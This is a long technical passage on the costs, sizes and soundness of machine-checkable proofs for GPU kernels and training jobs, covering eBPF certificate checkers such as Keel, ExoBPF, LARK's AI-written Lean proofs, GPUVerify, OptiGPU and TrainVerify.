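Runtime checks could take less time in this case. Huang and colleagues added tests to GPU kernels to confirm that each write landed in an expected buffer, and training slowed by 2% to 21% while the tests were active. Over 30 days, a 2% slowdown adds 14 hours, less than the 17 hours that load-time checks take, and the two break even at about 35 days. A 21% slowdown adds more than six days, and the load-time checks break even after about three days.

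The certificates are independent of each other, so 64 processor cores could check them in parallel in about 16 minutes if the work divided evenly. The break-even point against a 2% slowdown would then fall from 35 days to 13 hours. A developer could also submit the GPU kernels the day before, while the cluster was still busy with another job, and lose no accelerator time. The 17 hours of checking would then take up only an ordinary processor, whose time is far cheaper than that of thousands of accelerators.

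### Where the calculation fails

The formulas count a second of checking as a second of the job, but a check in the middle of a run can hold up every accelerator. In synchronised training, the accelerators exchange results at each step, so they all wait for the slowest. If a new data size makes the software compile a new GPU kernel, a one-minute check on one processor core could leave 10,000 accelerators idle, wasting 167 accelerator-hours. In a 30-day job, 432 such interruptions would take up 1% of the running time. The developer could avoid most of these interruptions by running the proof checker in the background while the job continued with a slower GPU kernel that had already passed, or by padding the data to a size that an existing certificate covered.

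Short interactive jobs may never reach the break-even point. If a researcher wanted to try an idea for five minutes using 50 new GPU kernels, checking them one at a time would take 50 minutes at a minute each. Runtime tests would add 6 to 63 seconds. The load-time checks might be a negligible share of a company's total computing, but they would interrupt the researcher's work every time the code changed. An experiment that used only standard library kernels would avoid the delay if those had already passed.

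A load-time check is least worthwhile for code that changes constantly, because each version runs only a few times. In one experiment in *SpecGen* (2026), two language models each spent 100 rounds trying to speed up each of ten GPU kernels. Writing a version took about 9 to 12 minutes on average. Testing it took 23 seconds for one model and 59 for the other, and measuring its speed took about 27 seconds more. A one-minute load-time check would make each round only 8% to 10% longer, but it would take about as long as testing and measuring combined. Checking all 2,000 versions would take 33 hours. Most versions would also run for far less than the break-even time, which is nearly 5 minutes if the alternative is a 21% slowdown and 50 minutes if it is a 2% slowdown.

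The producer of such code could build runtime tests into every trial version and try to prove them unnecessary only for the version it keeps. An accelerator that required certificates would still need one for each trial version, but it would be simpler, showing that the tests were in place. The simpler certificates might not be faster to check. When Necula and Lee added software fault isolation to their filters, the certificates were about as large and took about as long to check as those for the filters without added tests.

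## How large proofs are and how long they take to check

The break-even examples used checking times of 12.5 microseconds and 60 seconds, which differ by a factor of almost five million. Measured times for real certificates cover most of that range. A certificate's checking time depends on the property it proves, the length of the program, and how much of the reasoning the proof checker does itself.

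### What makes a proof long

Proofs usually grow slightly faster than the programs they cover. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, put the size of a safety proof at roughly the size of the program times the average number of live variables, which are those whose values the program will need again. The number of live variables matters because, when the policy concerns data types, Necula's method attaches to each loop an invariant that gives the type of every register still in use. A loop that keeps twenty values in registers needs twenty such facts, and a proof that each pass preserves all of them.

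A careless format can make a proof grow much faster. If a program doubles a number 30 times, the result written out in full is a sum of 2^30 (about a billion) copies of the original number. A format that stores each intermediate value once and refers back to it needs only 31 entries. Lookups can also take many steps. If checking a proof requires 1,000 lookups in a list of 1,000 variables, and each lookup takes one step per entry passed, the lookups alone take about half a million steps. Wu, Appel and Stump index the list so that each lookup takes one step.

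A property can be easy to prove and still need a long proof. *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) describes a compiler that turned Java programs into machine code with proofs of type safety, which guarantees, for instance, that a program never uses an ordinary number as a memory address. These proofs were mathematically simple but could be very large.

The size of a proof also depends on which rules it can take as given. A proof can be short if it can cite a trusted rule, such as one for reading a field of a Java object. A foundational proof must instead derive everything from the definitions of logic, arithmetic and the processor's instructions. Wu, Appel and Stump report that foundational proofs in a prototype at Princeton could be about 1,000 times as large as the program.

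The proof checker's built-in features shorten proofs. In the 33-step certificate for the 800-byte buffer, a single step proves that *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. The checker has a routine that puts any sum into a standard form and cancels opposite terms, so the certificate doesn't have to include each rearrangement. Another 20 steps show only that *u* keeps its value when the program converts it from 32 bits to 64 and back. The whole proof takes 852 bytes.

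### Shipping less than the whole proof

Necula stopped shipping the large Java proofs. The loader instead runs a simple prover that can apply any rule that fits the current goal. Where several rules fit, the prover reads the next few bits of a string supplied by the producer, which Necula calls an oracle, and applies the rule those bits select. Where only one rule fits, it reads no bits. For a proof with a hundred choices between two rules, the oracle is 100 bits, or 13 bytes. A wrong oracle leads the prover to a dead end and the loader rejects the program, so it still doesn't have to trust the producer. Necula reports that this let the system handle Java programs of up to 100,000 lines.

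An oracle makes the proof smaller but gives the loader more work. Wu, Appel and Stump point out that in principle the producer could send a single bit, meaning only that a proof exists, and leave the loader to find the proof. Checking could then take an enormous amount of time.

Java also has a lighter kind of annotation, the stack map, for programs in bytecode, the portable instruction format that Java compilers produce. When two branches of a program meet, the verifier must determine what type of value each register may hold there. Without a stack map, it works out the types from one branch, revises them after following the other, and repeats until nothing changes. A stack map lists the types at these points in advance, so the device only has to confirm them in one pass through the code. According to Oracle's *CLDC Byte Code Typechecker*, a specification for small devices, a typical verifier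 of this kind takes about 10 kilobytes of machine code and less than 100 bytes of working memory. The verifier rejects a program whose stack map is missing or wrong.

In a survey of bytecode verification, Leroy finds that annotations speed up checking less than one might expect, because a verifier without them usually examines each instruction at most twice. The memory they save matters more on a smart card.

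Colby, Lee and Necula (2000), in *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, give another set of sizes for Java programs compiled to machine code.

| What the producer ships | Size compared with the code | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational proof | about 1,000 times | Wu, Appel and Stump |
| Explicit proof using trusted rules | about 4 times | Wu, Appel and Stump |
| Explicit proof using trusted rules | 10–40% | Colby and colleagues |
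| Oracle string | 15% | Necula |
| Oracle string | about 12% | Wu, Appel and Stump |
| Oracle string | 5–10% (expected) | Colby and colleagues |
| Java types at branch targets | about 50% | Leroy |
| Java stack map | 5–15% of the class file | Oracle |

The two figures for explicit proofs differ by a factor of at least ten, although both describe systems that Necula helped to build. Necula's 2001 figures support the larger one, with oracles at 15% of the size of the code and proofs more than ten times the size of the oracles. The encoding or the sample programs may explain the difference. The figures for oracle strings agree much better. Wu, Appel and Stump add that these figures leave out the Java class files, which the producer also ships and which list the types of every procedure. The two Java annotation figures are not quite comparable, because Leroy's is a percentage of the code alone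 and Oracle's is a percentage of the whole class file.

Most of these small proofs also establish only a modest property. The compiler Colby and colleagues describe did not yet remove run-time array-bounds tests. A certificate that lets a GPU kernel drop such tests has to prove more, and would probably be larger relative to the code.

### Proofs only where the built-in analysis fails

Linux's eBPF verifier has produced the best measurements of load-time proof checking. Its own analysis settles most questions without a certificate. The eBPF Certificate Framework, which Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed to the Linux developers, asks for a proof only when that analysis gets stuck. It works as follows:

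1. The verifier reaches an operation that it cannot show to be safe.
2. It goes back along the path to find the instructions that affect the doubtful value, and records their arithmetic exactly, as formulas.
3. From these formulas it builds a condition whose proof would let the analysis continue. It then pauses and sends the condition to a program outside the operating-system kernel.
4. That program runs cvc5, an automatic solver that Linux does not have to trust, to find a proof.
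5. The proof checker inside Linux reads the proof. If it is valid, the verifier resumes with the tighter information.

Sun gives an example program with nine instructions. It takes a random 32-bit number and shifts it right by 31 places, which leaves 0 or −1 depending on the sign. A bitwise AND with −134 then gives 0 or −134. The next instructions run only if the value equals −136, so they never run. The verifier does not detect this, so it analyses the dead branch, finds that it reads an empty register, and would reject the program.

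A person can check this by trying two cases, but the proof from cvc5 has 715 steps and takes 17,244 bytes. That is about 240 times the size of the program, whose eBPF instructions take 8 bytes each. The proof uses about 24 bytes per step, close to the 26 in the 33-step certificate. The size of these certificates therefore grows with the number of reasoning steps, and a tiny program can need hundreds of steps.

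In Sun's tests, the framework accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and checking the largest took less than about three seconds.

Proofs this small depend on the verifier doing the rest of the reasoning, so the verifier stays in the trusted base.

### What Keel measured

Cai and colleagues tested Keel, their replacement for the framework's proof checker, on a larger version of the same collection. It contains 1,588 compiled eBPF files from projects such as the networking systems Cilium and Calico, and 1,891 stand-alone certificates. With either checker, Linux loaded 1,226 of the files and rejected 362. Outside Linux, both checkers accepted 1,522 of the certificates, and Keel also accepted 16 valid ones that the original checker did not.

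Sun explained in a later message to the Linux developers that many of the 1,588 files come from the same source code compiled with different settings, and that 512 remained after duplicates were removed. Programs with many compiled versions therefore count for more in the averages.

The 12 to 13 microseconds used in the break-even example applies to 98.6% of the certificates that Linux checked while loading the files, with either checker. The rest were larger, with a median size of 5.4 kilobytes, and took a median of 110 microseconds with the older checker and 55 with Keel. Small certificates took about the same time with both checkers, which suggests that most of the 12 microseconds goes on fixed work, such as copying the certificate and reserving memory, that a shorter proof would not reduce.

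Cai and colleagues found that Keel's speed advantage over the older checker grew with certificate size. Keel was twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of certificates, 3.4 times as fast on those of 16 to 32 kilobytes, and 8.1 times as fast on the largest certificate that both accepted, a 5.6-megabyte one tested outside Linux. The older checker stores every new expression separately, even if it already holds an identical one, and has to compare expressions part by part to see whether they are equal. Keel stores each expression once, so it only compares two index numbers.

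Sun describes checking as a linear scan. The older checker does read each step once, but the work per step can grow with the size of the expressions in it. It checked 5.4 kilobytes in 110 microseconds, or about 50 megabytes a second, but took three seconds to check 8.4 megabytes, or about 3 megabytes a second. The two measurements come from different tests, but the large gap between them is consistent with Keel's growing advantage. At the slower rate, the older checker would take about two seconds to check the 5.6-megabyte certificate, while Keel would take about a quarter of a second.

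Keel is faster than the older checker but uses slightly more memory. Checking the median certificate takes 13 kilobytes at peak, compared with 10 for the older checker, and checking the largest takes 9.5 megabytes, compared with 8.5. During a check, Keel repeatedly discards expressions that no later step will use. Without this, the largest certificate would need 28.9 megabytes.

### Certificates written to exhaust the checker

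A loader accepts certificates from anyone, so it has to withstand certificates designed to waste its time. An attacker could use the number that doubles 30 times. In the format that Keel reads, each doubling takes 12 bytes, so the whole expression fits in 360 bytes, but a checker that walked through it in full would visit about a billion parts. With 50 doublings, the expression takes 600 bytes, and at a nanosecond per part the walk would last 13 days. If an accelerator runs programs only after they have been checked, one such certificate could block every program waiting behind it.

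Keel guards against this with a time counter and a memory counter, each set in proportion to the number of bytes it receives. Before starting a loop or reserving memory whose size depends on the input, Keel subtracts the time or memory needed from the matching counter, and it rejects the certificate if too little is left. These limits can make Keel reject a safe program, but they can't make it accept an unsafe one.

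Cai and colleagues proved in Lean that Keel always finishes in time and memory proportional to the size of its input. The counters made this much easier because checking stops when a certificate uses up its budget, even if the certificate makes every lookup collide. Otherwise, the proof would have had to show that no certificate can produce an awkwardly shaped expression or an overcrowded lookup table.

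Removing the protective counters made the ten largest certificates only 2% faster to check, and no certificate in the collection ran out of budget. In a mutation test, 64 million altered certificates caused no crashes, hangs or memory leaks in Keel.

The older checker limits the size of a proof instead. Sun set the limit at 8 megabytes, almost exactly the size of the largest proof in the benchmarks. A size limit alone would not stop the 600-byte certificate if the checker walked through expressions in full. If the checker is also proven to run in linear time, the limit gives an accelerator's designer a fixed maximum time for each check.

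### Thirteen bugs in a fast checker

Sun notes that two rules would in theory be enough for any proof the framework needs. One breaks arithmetic down into operations on single bits, and the other, called resolution, combines logical statements. The checker has 50 rules because, according to Sun, the extra ones make proofs smaller. One of the 50 uses a table of algebraic identities, which has 164 entries in Keel.

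Each rule in a checker is also a possible source of mistakes. The previous checker accepted some steps without checking them, and it also had six rules that were wrong in some cases, several missing checks on inputs, and two memory errors in its own code. Unchecked steps were common in honest certificates too, making up 7.2% of all steps in the 361 files that Cai and colleagues examined for unchecked steps.

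One wrong rule lets the solver compare *y* with *x* instead of comparing *y* × *a* with *x* × *a*. This simplification works for ordinary whole numbers, but an 8-bit signed number must be between −128 and 127. With *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, *y* × *a* should be 128 but wraps around to −128. The computer therefore finds *y* × *a* smaller than *x* × *a*, even though *y* is larger than *x*.

The rule makes a true statement equal to a false one, so it can be used to prove anything. Cai and colleagues used it to write a 13-step certificate that reaches a contradiction without using the formula it is supposed to refute. The older checker accepted this certificate for every formula, which meant it could approve any doubtful operation. The team found the bug when they tried and failed to prove the rule correct in Lean. Keel's version of the rule adds the missing condition that the result must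 be wide enough to hold the full product.

Necula's earlier checker for Java relied on about 26,000 lines of trusted code, including 23,000 to compute the verification condition and 700 for the typing rules. Wu, Appel and Stump report that other researchers found one of the typing rules unsound. The foundational prototype cut the trusted code to about 2,700 lines, but this made its proofs enormous.

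Wu, Appel and Stump then found a way to keep both the certificates and the trusted base small. The producer first sends the rules, each with a machine-checkable proof that it is sound, and the loader checks those proofs once. After that, each program needs only a small certificate that uses the rules. This added 366 lines to the trusted base. Keel applies the same idea earlier, when its developers build it. Every entry in its table has a Lean proof, and adding an entry requires no change to the checker's code. Cai and colleagues added 13 entries, with a median of 35 lines of Lean per entry.

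Proving the checker itself correct took far more work. The two proofs that connect Keel's C code to its specification and its resource limits come to about 65,000 lines, roughly ten for each line of C. AI tools helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them all. Linux still depends on the correctness of a 268-line program that prints Keel's code in C.

These bugs matter even more when the loader checks only once. If a forged certificate passes the load-time check, its program is treated like a properly proved one for as long as the verdict lasts, and finding the bug later does not by itself revoke verdicts already given.

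### Proofs that run to megabytes

Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, described ExoBPF, a prototype that did without the eBPF verifier and accepted a program only with a complete Lean proof of its safety. They wrote a new verifier in Lean and proved once that it never accepts an unsafe program. The proof for each program then combined this general theorem with a demonstration that the new verifier accepts the program.

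| Part of the proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The new verifier is correct | 28 megabytes | 7.5 seconds |
| The verifier accepts the example program | 8 kilobytes | 1.3 seconds |

The general part of the proof is the same for every program, so a loader could check it once and keep it. For 1,000 programs like the example, that would cut the total checking time from about two and a half hours to 22 minutes.

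The 8-kilobyte part takes much longer to check than its size suggests. Keel checks a 5.4-kilobyte certificate about 20,000 times as fast, although that certificate covers only one doubtful step and the ExoBPF proof covers a whole program. The 8-kilobyte part is probably slow because Lean's logic lets one short step stand for a long calculation. A statement that the verifier accepts the program takes few bytes, but the checker has to work through the verifier's run to confirm it. The steps that Keel reads have a proved limit on how much work they take to check.

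ExoBPF could also produce proofs with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. ExoBPF translated the safety question into a formula about single bits and embedded the solver's certificate in the Lean proof. Nelson and colleagues found that this method was more general but produced larger proofs that took longer to check. Multiplication makes the formula especially large, because multiplying two 64-bit numbers involves more than 2,000 products of single bits, even if the program keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the result.

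Cai and colleagues write that ExoBPF's proofs were very large and that the project ended. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) replaces general Lean proofs with a restricted format that lists the invariants and a fixed set of eBPF-specific reasoning steps, with explicit limits on the checker's work. In early experiments, the checker did particularly well on larger programs with many paths and loops, because the certificate supplied facts that the Linux verifier would otherwise have to search for. The prototype covers only part of eBPF.

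### Which figures apply to GPU programs

The time per byte is the easiest figure to carry over from eBPF filters to GPU kernels, because a proof checker handles a formula about the address *out* + 4*i* the same way for both. If a GPU kernel needed 200 certificates, checking them would take 2.5 milliseconds if all were as small as most of the Linux ones (12.5 microseconds each), or 11 milliseconds if all were like the larger ones (55 microseconds each). For a job with 1,000 such kernels, checking would take between 2.5 and 11 seconds.

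Much larger certificates would still add little overhead. The checkers for ExoBPF's general theorem and Sun's largest proof both processed about 3 to 4 megabytes a second. At 3 megabytes a second, one processor core would take about 7.2 hours to check certificates averaging 78 megabytes for each of 1,000 GPU kernels. That is 1% of a 30-day job, even if the whole cluster sat idle during the check. At the same speed, the 60-second checks assumed earlier would correspond to certificates of about 180 megabytes.

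These rates come from ordinary processors, and Cai and colleagues ran their tests on a server. A small secure processor beside the accelerator might be ten times slower, and it might not have the 9.5 megabytes of working memory that Keel needed for its largest certificate.

The sizes are much harder to extrapolate to accelerators. The Linux certificates are small partly because each one fills a single gap in an analysis Linux already performs. An accelerator without a comparable verifier would need a certificate for the entire GPU kernel. Honeycomb's validator could serve as the verifier, with certificates only for the accesses it cannot bound, but the validator would then remain in the trusted base.

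Each Linux certificate covers one path through one program, but a proof that a GPU kernel has no data race must cover every pair of threads that might access the same memory. Matrix code also computes addresses by multiplication, typically as the row number times the row length plus the column number. Cai and colleagues note that multiplication is much harder for a solver to handle than comparison, so proofs about these addresses could be many times larger than those for simple offsets.

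The Java ratios are the least useful guide, since an oracle string 15% the size of the code is enough for type safety but gives little indication of how large a proof of memory bounds or correct results would be. For certificates written in Lean, such as LARK's, size does not predict checking time. The same checker processed ExoBPF's two parts at rates that differed by a factor of about 600.

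## Certificates for GPU kernels and whole training jobs

The proofs measured so far concern packet filters, Java programs and single steps in eBPF code. LARK's certificates cover GPU kernels from real AI software, and each one proves that the kernel matches a reference written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Such a proof guarantees much more than a proof that the kernel stays inside its buffers, and it takes much more work to find.

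### How LARK proves a GPU kernel correct

A proof about a GPU kernel needs a mathematical description of the GPU. Zhang and colleagues defined theirs in Lean in advance for PTX, NVIDIA's higher-level CUDA, and AMD's HIP. The description represents the GPU as a state, consisting of the contents of memory and every thread's registers, and each instruction as a function from one state to the next. If an instruction fails, for instance by reading an empty memory cell, there is no next state. A GPU kernel that can reach such a point gets no certificate.

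This description is part of the trusted base, so the team tested it by running each instruction on a real GPU with random inputs and comparing the results. They found one error, where the instruction for 2^*x* was defined as e^*x*. With that definition, Lean would have accepted proofs that might not hold on the real GPU.

Thread order is harder to deal with, because thousands of threads run at once and no proof can go through every possible order. LARK's model runs the threads one after another, which is valid only if their order doesn't affect the result. LARK therefore divides each launch into phases that end at barriers, and requires a proof that within a phase no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes.

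For the filling kernel this proof is short. Thread *i* writes the four bytes that start at *out* + 4*i*. For any two different threads, these starting addresses are at least four bytes apart, so the writes cannot overlap. This argument covers every pair of threads at once, so the proof does not grow with the number of threads. In the benchmark runs on PTX and CUDA, ordinary code generated all the race proofs without any AI. To conclude from the absence of races that every execution order gives the same result, LARK relies on an established theorem about parallel programs, which it assumes without proving in Lean.

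AI agents write the rest, in two proofs. A GPU kernel in PTX consists of registers and jumps, with no matrices or sums for a proof by induction to work on. One agent therefore rewrites it as a program with explicit loops. Agents must first prove that the new program does the same thing as the original, and then that it matches the PyTorch reference. Lean checks every attempt and returns its error messages, and the agent tries again, for at most 8 to 16 rounds depending on the model.

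The certificate is a separate Lean project that contains the description of the GPU, the GPU kernel, the preconditions and the proofs. Anyone can rebuild it with the public Lean tools.

### Nine certificates and a harmless race

Zhang and colleagues began with benchmark tasks. GLM 5.3, the strongest of four small models, proved 10 of 12 single operations in PTX, and the two weakest proved only 3. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 proved all five GPU kernels in a harder set, each of which combines several operations. Every model failed to prove one particular type of convolution. The theorem was true, but the agents ran out of rounds or money, so a rejection by LARK does not mean that a GPU kernel is wrong.

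A valid proof is worth little if the theorem is too weak to separate correct programs from faulty ones. To test the theorem, the team made 42 faulty versions of three verified GPU kernels, each with one change, such as a wrong operator, a missing barrier or a shifted loop bound. LARK rejected all 42:

- 11 failed fixed checks on the code
- 10 had a race
- 18 computed a different function from the reference
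- 3 needed a precondition that the task did not supply

LARK should also catch the edit that made the filling kernel store *i* instead of *v*, which the buffer policy allowed. The sample of mutants is small, but soundness doesn't depend on it because Lean checks every proof.

The ten production GPU kernels came from open-source projects for running and training language models, including vLLM and SGLang. The rejected one computes a softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities. In its last pass, each thread reads a cell of the output row, and threads with no work to do discard the value. These idle threads all read the last cell, which another thread may be writing at that moment. The output is correct either way, so no test of the results could find this race. LARK's agent found it after 10 turns, at about a tenth of the usual cost of a proof. After a one-line change that stopped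 idle threads from reading the cell, LARK verified the kernel. An accelerator with the same rule would refuse the original kernel, although its output is correct.

Testing can also miss races that cause errors. SentryWard found one in a kernel from FlashMLA, a GPU library for the attention step in language models. The kernel passed all 1,534 test cases on an NVIDIA B200, but 637 of them gave wrong outputs when Wu and colleagues delayed one group of threads before its last read.

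### Proved GPU kernels can be fast

LARK verified 15 of the 17 GPU kernels in the PTX benchmark tasks. The 17 kernels take 2 to 11 microseconds each on an NVIDIA H100. On average, they ran 5.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, 2.6 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler, and, for operations that a vendor library offered, 1.5 times as fast as the best such library.

Batched matrix multiplication was an exception. The PTX version took 1.3 times as long as NVIDIA's library and the CUDA version 2.3 times, and LARK certified neither. NVIDIA's library uses asynchronous instructions, which let the matrix units and copying hardware work in the background while threads carry on, and LARK rejects any GPU kernel that contains them. LARK did certify a HIP version for AMD's MI300X, which took 2.0 times as long as AMD's library. If batched multiplication took up half of a job's running time,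 and the accelerator accepted only the certified version, the job would take about 50% longer, far more than any plausible load-time check would add.

Proofs about asynchronous instructions are possible but long. Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, used AI models to write Lean proofs for nine small PTX programs, 454 instructions in all. The proofs came to 34,034 lines, or about 75 per instruction. A plain matrix multiplication needed 46 lines of proof per instruction, and an asynchronous version for the H100 needed 173. They wrote all nine programs by hand to keep them simple, and they expect compiler output to be harder.

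SentryWard also handles asynchronous GPU kernels automatically, but only for fixed data sizes. Wu and colleagues used it to look for unnecessary synchronisation by deleting barriers and waits one at a time, keeping each deletion if the kernel still passed. They could delete at least one from 83 of 95 kernels. The median improvement in running time was 1.0%, and the largest was 15%. For those kernels, the time saved would offset some of the time spent checking.

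### What a LARK certificate leaves out

LARK's theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors. A GPU kernel that loses accuracy by adding tiny numbers to huge ones can still get a certificate, and Zhang and colleagues rely on tests to catch this loss. This limitation matters little for a rule about memory, because GPU kernels compute addresses from whole numbers.

The gap in memory safety matters much more. Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the filling kernel so that thread 0 also writes *v* to an address a gigabyte past the end of the buffer. The theorem remains true, because the buffer still ends up with the right contents, no two threads touch the same cell, and memory in LARK's model is unbounded. On a real GPU, the extra write could overwrite another program's data or the code of a GPU kernel that the loader has already checked.

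Out-of-bounds reads are a smaller problem because the theorem must hold for every starting state that meets the preconditions, including states in which the cells outside the program's buffers hold nothing. Reading such a cell causes a fault, so a certified GPU kernel should not be able to read beyond its own buffers.

A LARK certificate alone would therefore not be enough for a loader whose first task is to keep programs out of each other's memory. The certificate proves that the arithmetic is right, but not that every write satisfies 0 ≤ *i* < *m*. The missing proof may be easy to add. To build its race proofs, LARK already works out which addresses each thread writes, and the preconditions give the size and position of each buffer. For the filling kernel, the extra step is the six-line proof from the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues have not tried this, and addresses that depend on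 data would remain difficult.

A loader that checked only memory safety could also skip the two proofs that AI agents write, which used more than 90% of the tokens in the benchmark runs on PTX and CUDA. Race proofs alone would often use no tokens, but agents had to help with them for five of the ten production GPU kernels.

Koska and colleagues leave a related gap by assuming that the GPU kernel never performs an operation that NVIDIA's specification leaves undefined, such as a misaligned memory access. Proving this about PTX is difficult because NVIDIA's compiler may reorder instructions. In their example, a thread reads *x*, performs an undefined operation if *x* = 1, and then writes 1 to *y*. A second thread copies *y* into *x*. If the first thread follows the program's order, *x* can never become 1. If the compiler moves the write ahead of the read, the second thread can copy the 1 into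 *x* before the first thread reads it, which triggers the undefined operation. A proof about the final machine code would avoid the problem, but NVIDIA has not fully documented that code.

### Narrower proofs and proofs that follow the code

GPUVerify, which a team at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research began in 2011, has the narrower goal of proving that a GPU kernel has no data races and no barrier divergence, which occurs when some threads in a group reach a barrier that others never reach. Donaldson, who worked on GPUVerify, explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that it checks two arbitrary threads and assumes that shared memory may hold anything, to allow for whatever the other threads do. The argument about threads *i* and *j* in the filling kernel uses the same idea. According to *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016),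 GPUVerify turns the kernel into a sequential program with assertions, and if none of them can fail, the original kernel has neither defect.

The assumption about shared memory causes false alarms. Suppose one phase fills a table *b* with distinct positions, and in the next phase each thread writes to a[b[i]]. No two threads collide, but GPUVerify's analysis no longer includes the fact that the positions are distinct, so it reports a possible race. Donaldson says that such kernels were a minority, and that unpredictable solvers limited the tool more than program size did. Swapping one solver for another could change the running time dramatically. A loader needs a known maximum time for each check, and GPUVerify provides neither this bound nor a certificate that a simpler program could read.

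*Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (de Castelnau, 2026) presents OptiGPU, a prototype that turns a proven CPU program into a GPU kernel instead of proving the finished kernel directly. The programmer first writes a simple CPU program and proves it correct. To sum an array, for example, the proof needs the invariant that after *i* steps the running total equals the sum of the first *i* elements. The programmer then lists transformations, such as splitting a loop into blocks or spreading it over threads. OptiGPU applies each one to both the program and its proof, then checks that the proof still holds. The resulting CUDA code has no races or deadlocks and computes the right answer.

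OptiGPU's logic also covers the property that LARK omits. It is a form of separation logic, in which a program may touch a memory cell only if it holds a permission for that cell. If a contract grants permission for *n* cells of an array, a write to any other cell cannot be proved safe. De Castelnau tried OptiGPU on only two small programs, a matrix transpose and a parallel sum. OptiGPU does not support the matrix units or asynchronous instructions that fast training code uses, and its reasoning rules have no soundness proof yet.

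| System | What it proves | Who finds the proof | What a loader could re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUVerify | No races, no barrier divergence | Automatic solver | Nothing; it would have to rerun the tool |
| SentryWard | No races, safe reuse of memory, correct result, at fixed sizes | Automatic solver | Nothing; it would have to rerun the tool |
| LARK | No races, correct result | AI agents | A Lean project |
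| OptiGPU | No races, no deadlocks, memory permissions, correct result | Programmer, then automatic transformations | The program with its proof annotations |

### What a proof costs to find, and to check

Zhang and colleagues report how many tokens each verified production GPU kernel used, but not the dollar cost. Two other figures from their experiments can be used to estimate it at the prices they paid in 2026. GLM 5.3's benchmark runs cost $73 and used 466 million input tokens per certificate, including failures, or about 16 cents per million tokens. One Opus 5.5 run used 222 million input tokens, exceeded a $140 spending limit and finished under a $200 limit, so it cost 63 to 90 cents per million. Both rates include the cost of output tokens. They are low because most of the input is earlier conversation that the agent resends every turn, which providers bill at a discount.

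| GPU kernel | Model | Input tokens (millions) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, rotary position embedding | GLM 5.3 | 153 | $24 |
| vLLM, gated activation | GLM 5.3 | 193 | $30 |
| vLLM, normalisation | GLM 5.3 | 294 | $46 |
| SGLang, normalisation | GLM 5.3 | 529 | $83 |
| FlashInfer, normalisation | Opus 5.5 | 63 | $39–56 |
| SGLang, addition and normalisation | Opus 5.5 | 70 | $44–63 |
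| flash-attention-minimal, attention | Opus 5.5 | 117 | $74–105 |
| vLLM, normalisation and rotary embedding | Opus 5.5 | 146 | $92–100 |
| vLLM, matrix multiplication | Opus 5.5 | 223 | $140–200 |

The nine certificates cost roughly $570 to $710 in total, or $65 to $80 each. Spending limits on these runs capped the total at $1,100, or about $120 each. These figures exclude the work of rewriting each GPU kernel into a form that LARK accepts and of writing the PyTorch reference in Lean. Within each model, token use grew roughly in line with the length of the compiled program, so long GPU kernels would cost more.

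At $70 each, proofs would be expensive for code that changes constantly. Proofs for the 2,000 trial versions in the *SpecGen* experiment would cost $140,000.

Zhang and colleagues give no certificate sizes or re-checking times, but their settings allow a rough estimate. The parts of a run that need no AI took at most 352 seconds, and each Lean check during the search had a limit of 150 seconds. If a re-check consists of those parts and one final check of each of the two agent-written proofs, it takes at most about 11 minutes. It could take longer if Lean checked the proofs in several pieces. At an assumed $1 an hour for the computer, an 11-minute re-check would cost 18 cents, about 400 times less than finding the certificate.

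Eleven minutes is still much longer than the 60 seconds assumed in the break-even examples. At that rate, checking 1,000 GPU kernels would take about 180 hours on one processor core, or a little under three hours on 64 cores. Rebuilding a Lean project also requires the full Lean software and its large library of mathematics, because the files contain instructions for constructing the proof as well as the proof itself. A small secure processor beside an accelerator could hardly do this, so a design like flexHEG would need to receive the finished proof in a simpler format or have another machine do the check.

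### Why proofs about GPU kernels do not add up to a proof about a job

Some rules proved for individual GPU kernels also hold for whole jobs without further proof. For example, if every launch writes only inside its own buffers, so does any sequence of launches, provided the preconditions hold at each launch. Rules about what the job computes do not extend in this way.

Suppose two accelerators each process half of the training data and compute part of a gradient, the quantity that determines how to adjust the model. One gets 3 and the other gets 5, and both need the total, 8, for the next step. If the training software leaves out the exchange that produces this total, one accelerator continues with 3 and the other with 5. Every GPU kernel still does what its certificate proves, but the job trains the model incorrectly.

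Koska and colleagues take a first step towards proofs about jobs by verifying three launches in a row, which together route words to one of two sub-networks and combine the results. Their model requires each launch to start with the memory that the previous one left behind. It covers one GPU at a time and assumes that the host does not change memory while a GPU kernel runs.

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, work at the level of the job. Developers usually write a model as if one enormous device would run it. Training software then splits the work over thousands of GPUs and adds the communication between them, which produces an execution plan. TrainVerify proves that the plan computes the same results as the single-device version, in four steps:

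1. It represents one full training step, on a single device, as a graph of mathematical operations, including the updates to the model.
2. It represents the execution plan as a second graph, with the operations divided among GPUs and the communication included.
3. It uses the training software's records to match each piece of data in the plan to the part of the original it came from.
4. It replaces the numbers with symbols and uses the solver Z3 to check that the pieces always recombine into the original.

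In the example with 3 and 5, step 3 records that the two partial gradients should add up to the full one, and step 4 fails because neither accelerator ever holds the sum.

Checking a large model directly would be too much for the solver to handle, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages, checks the stages in parallel, and shrinks the matrices. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, and Lu and colleagues prove that a plan that is correct for suitable small matrices is also correct at full size. The small matrices must keep at least two entries along any dimension that the operation sums over, because with only one entry there would be no addition to check.

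| Model | GPUs in the plan | Verification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
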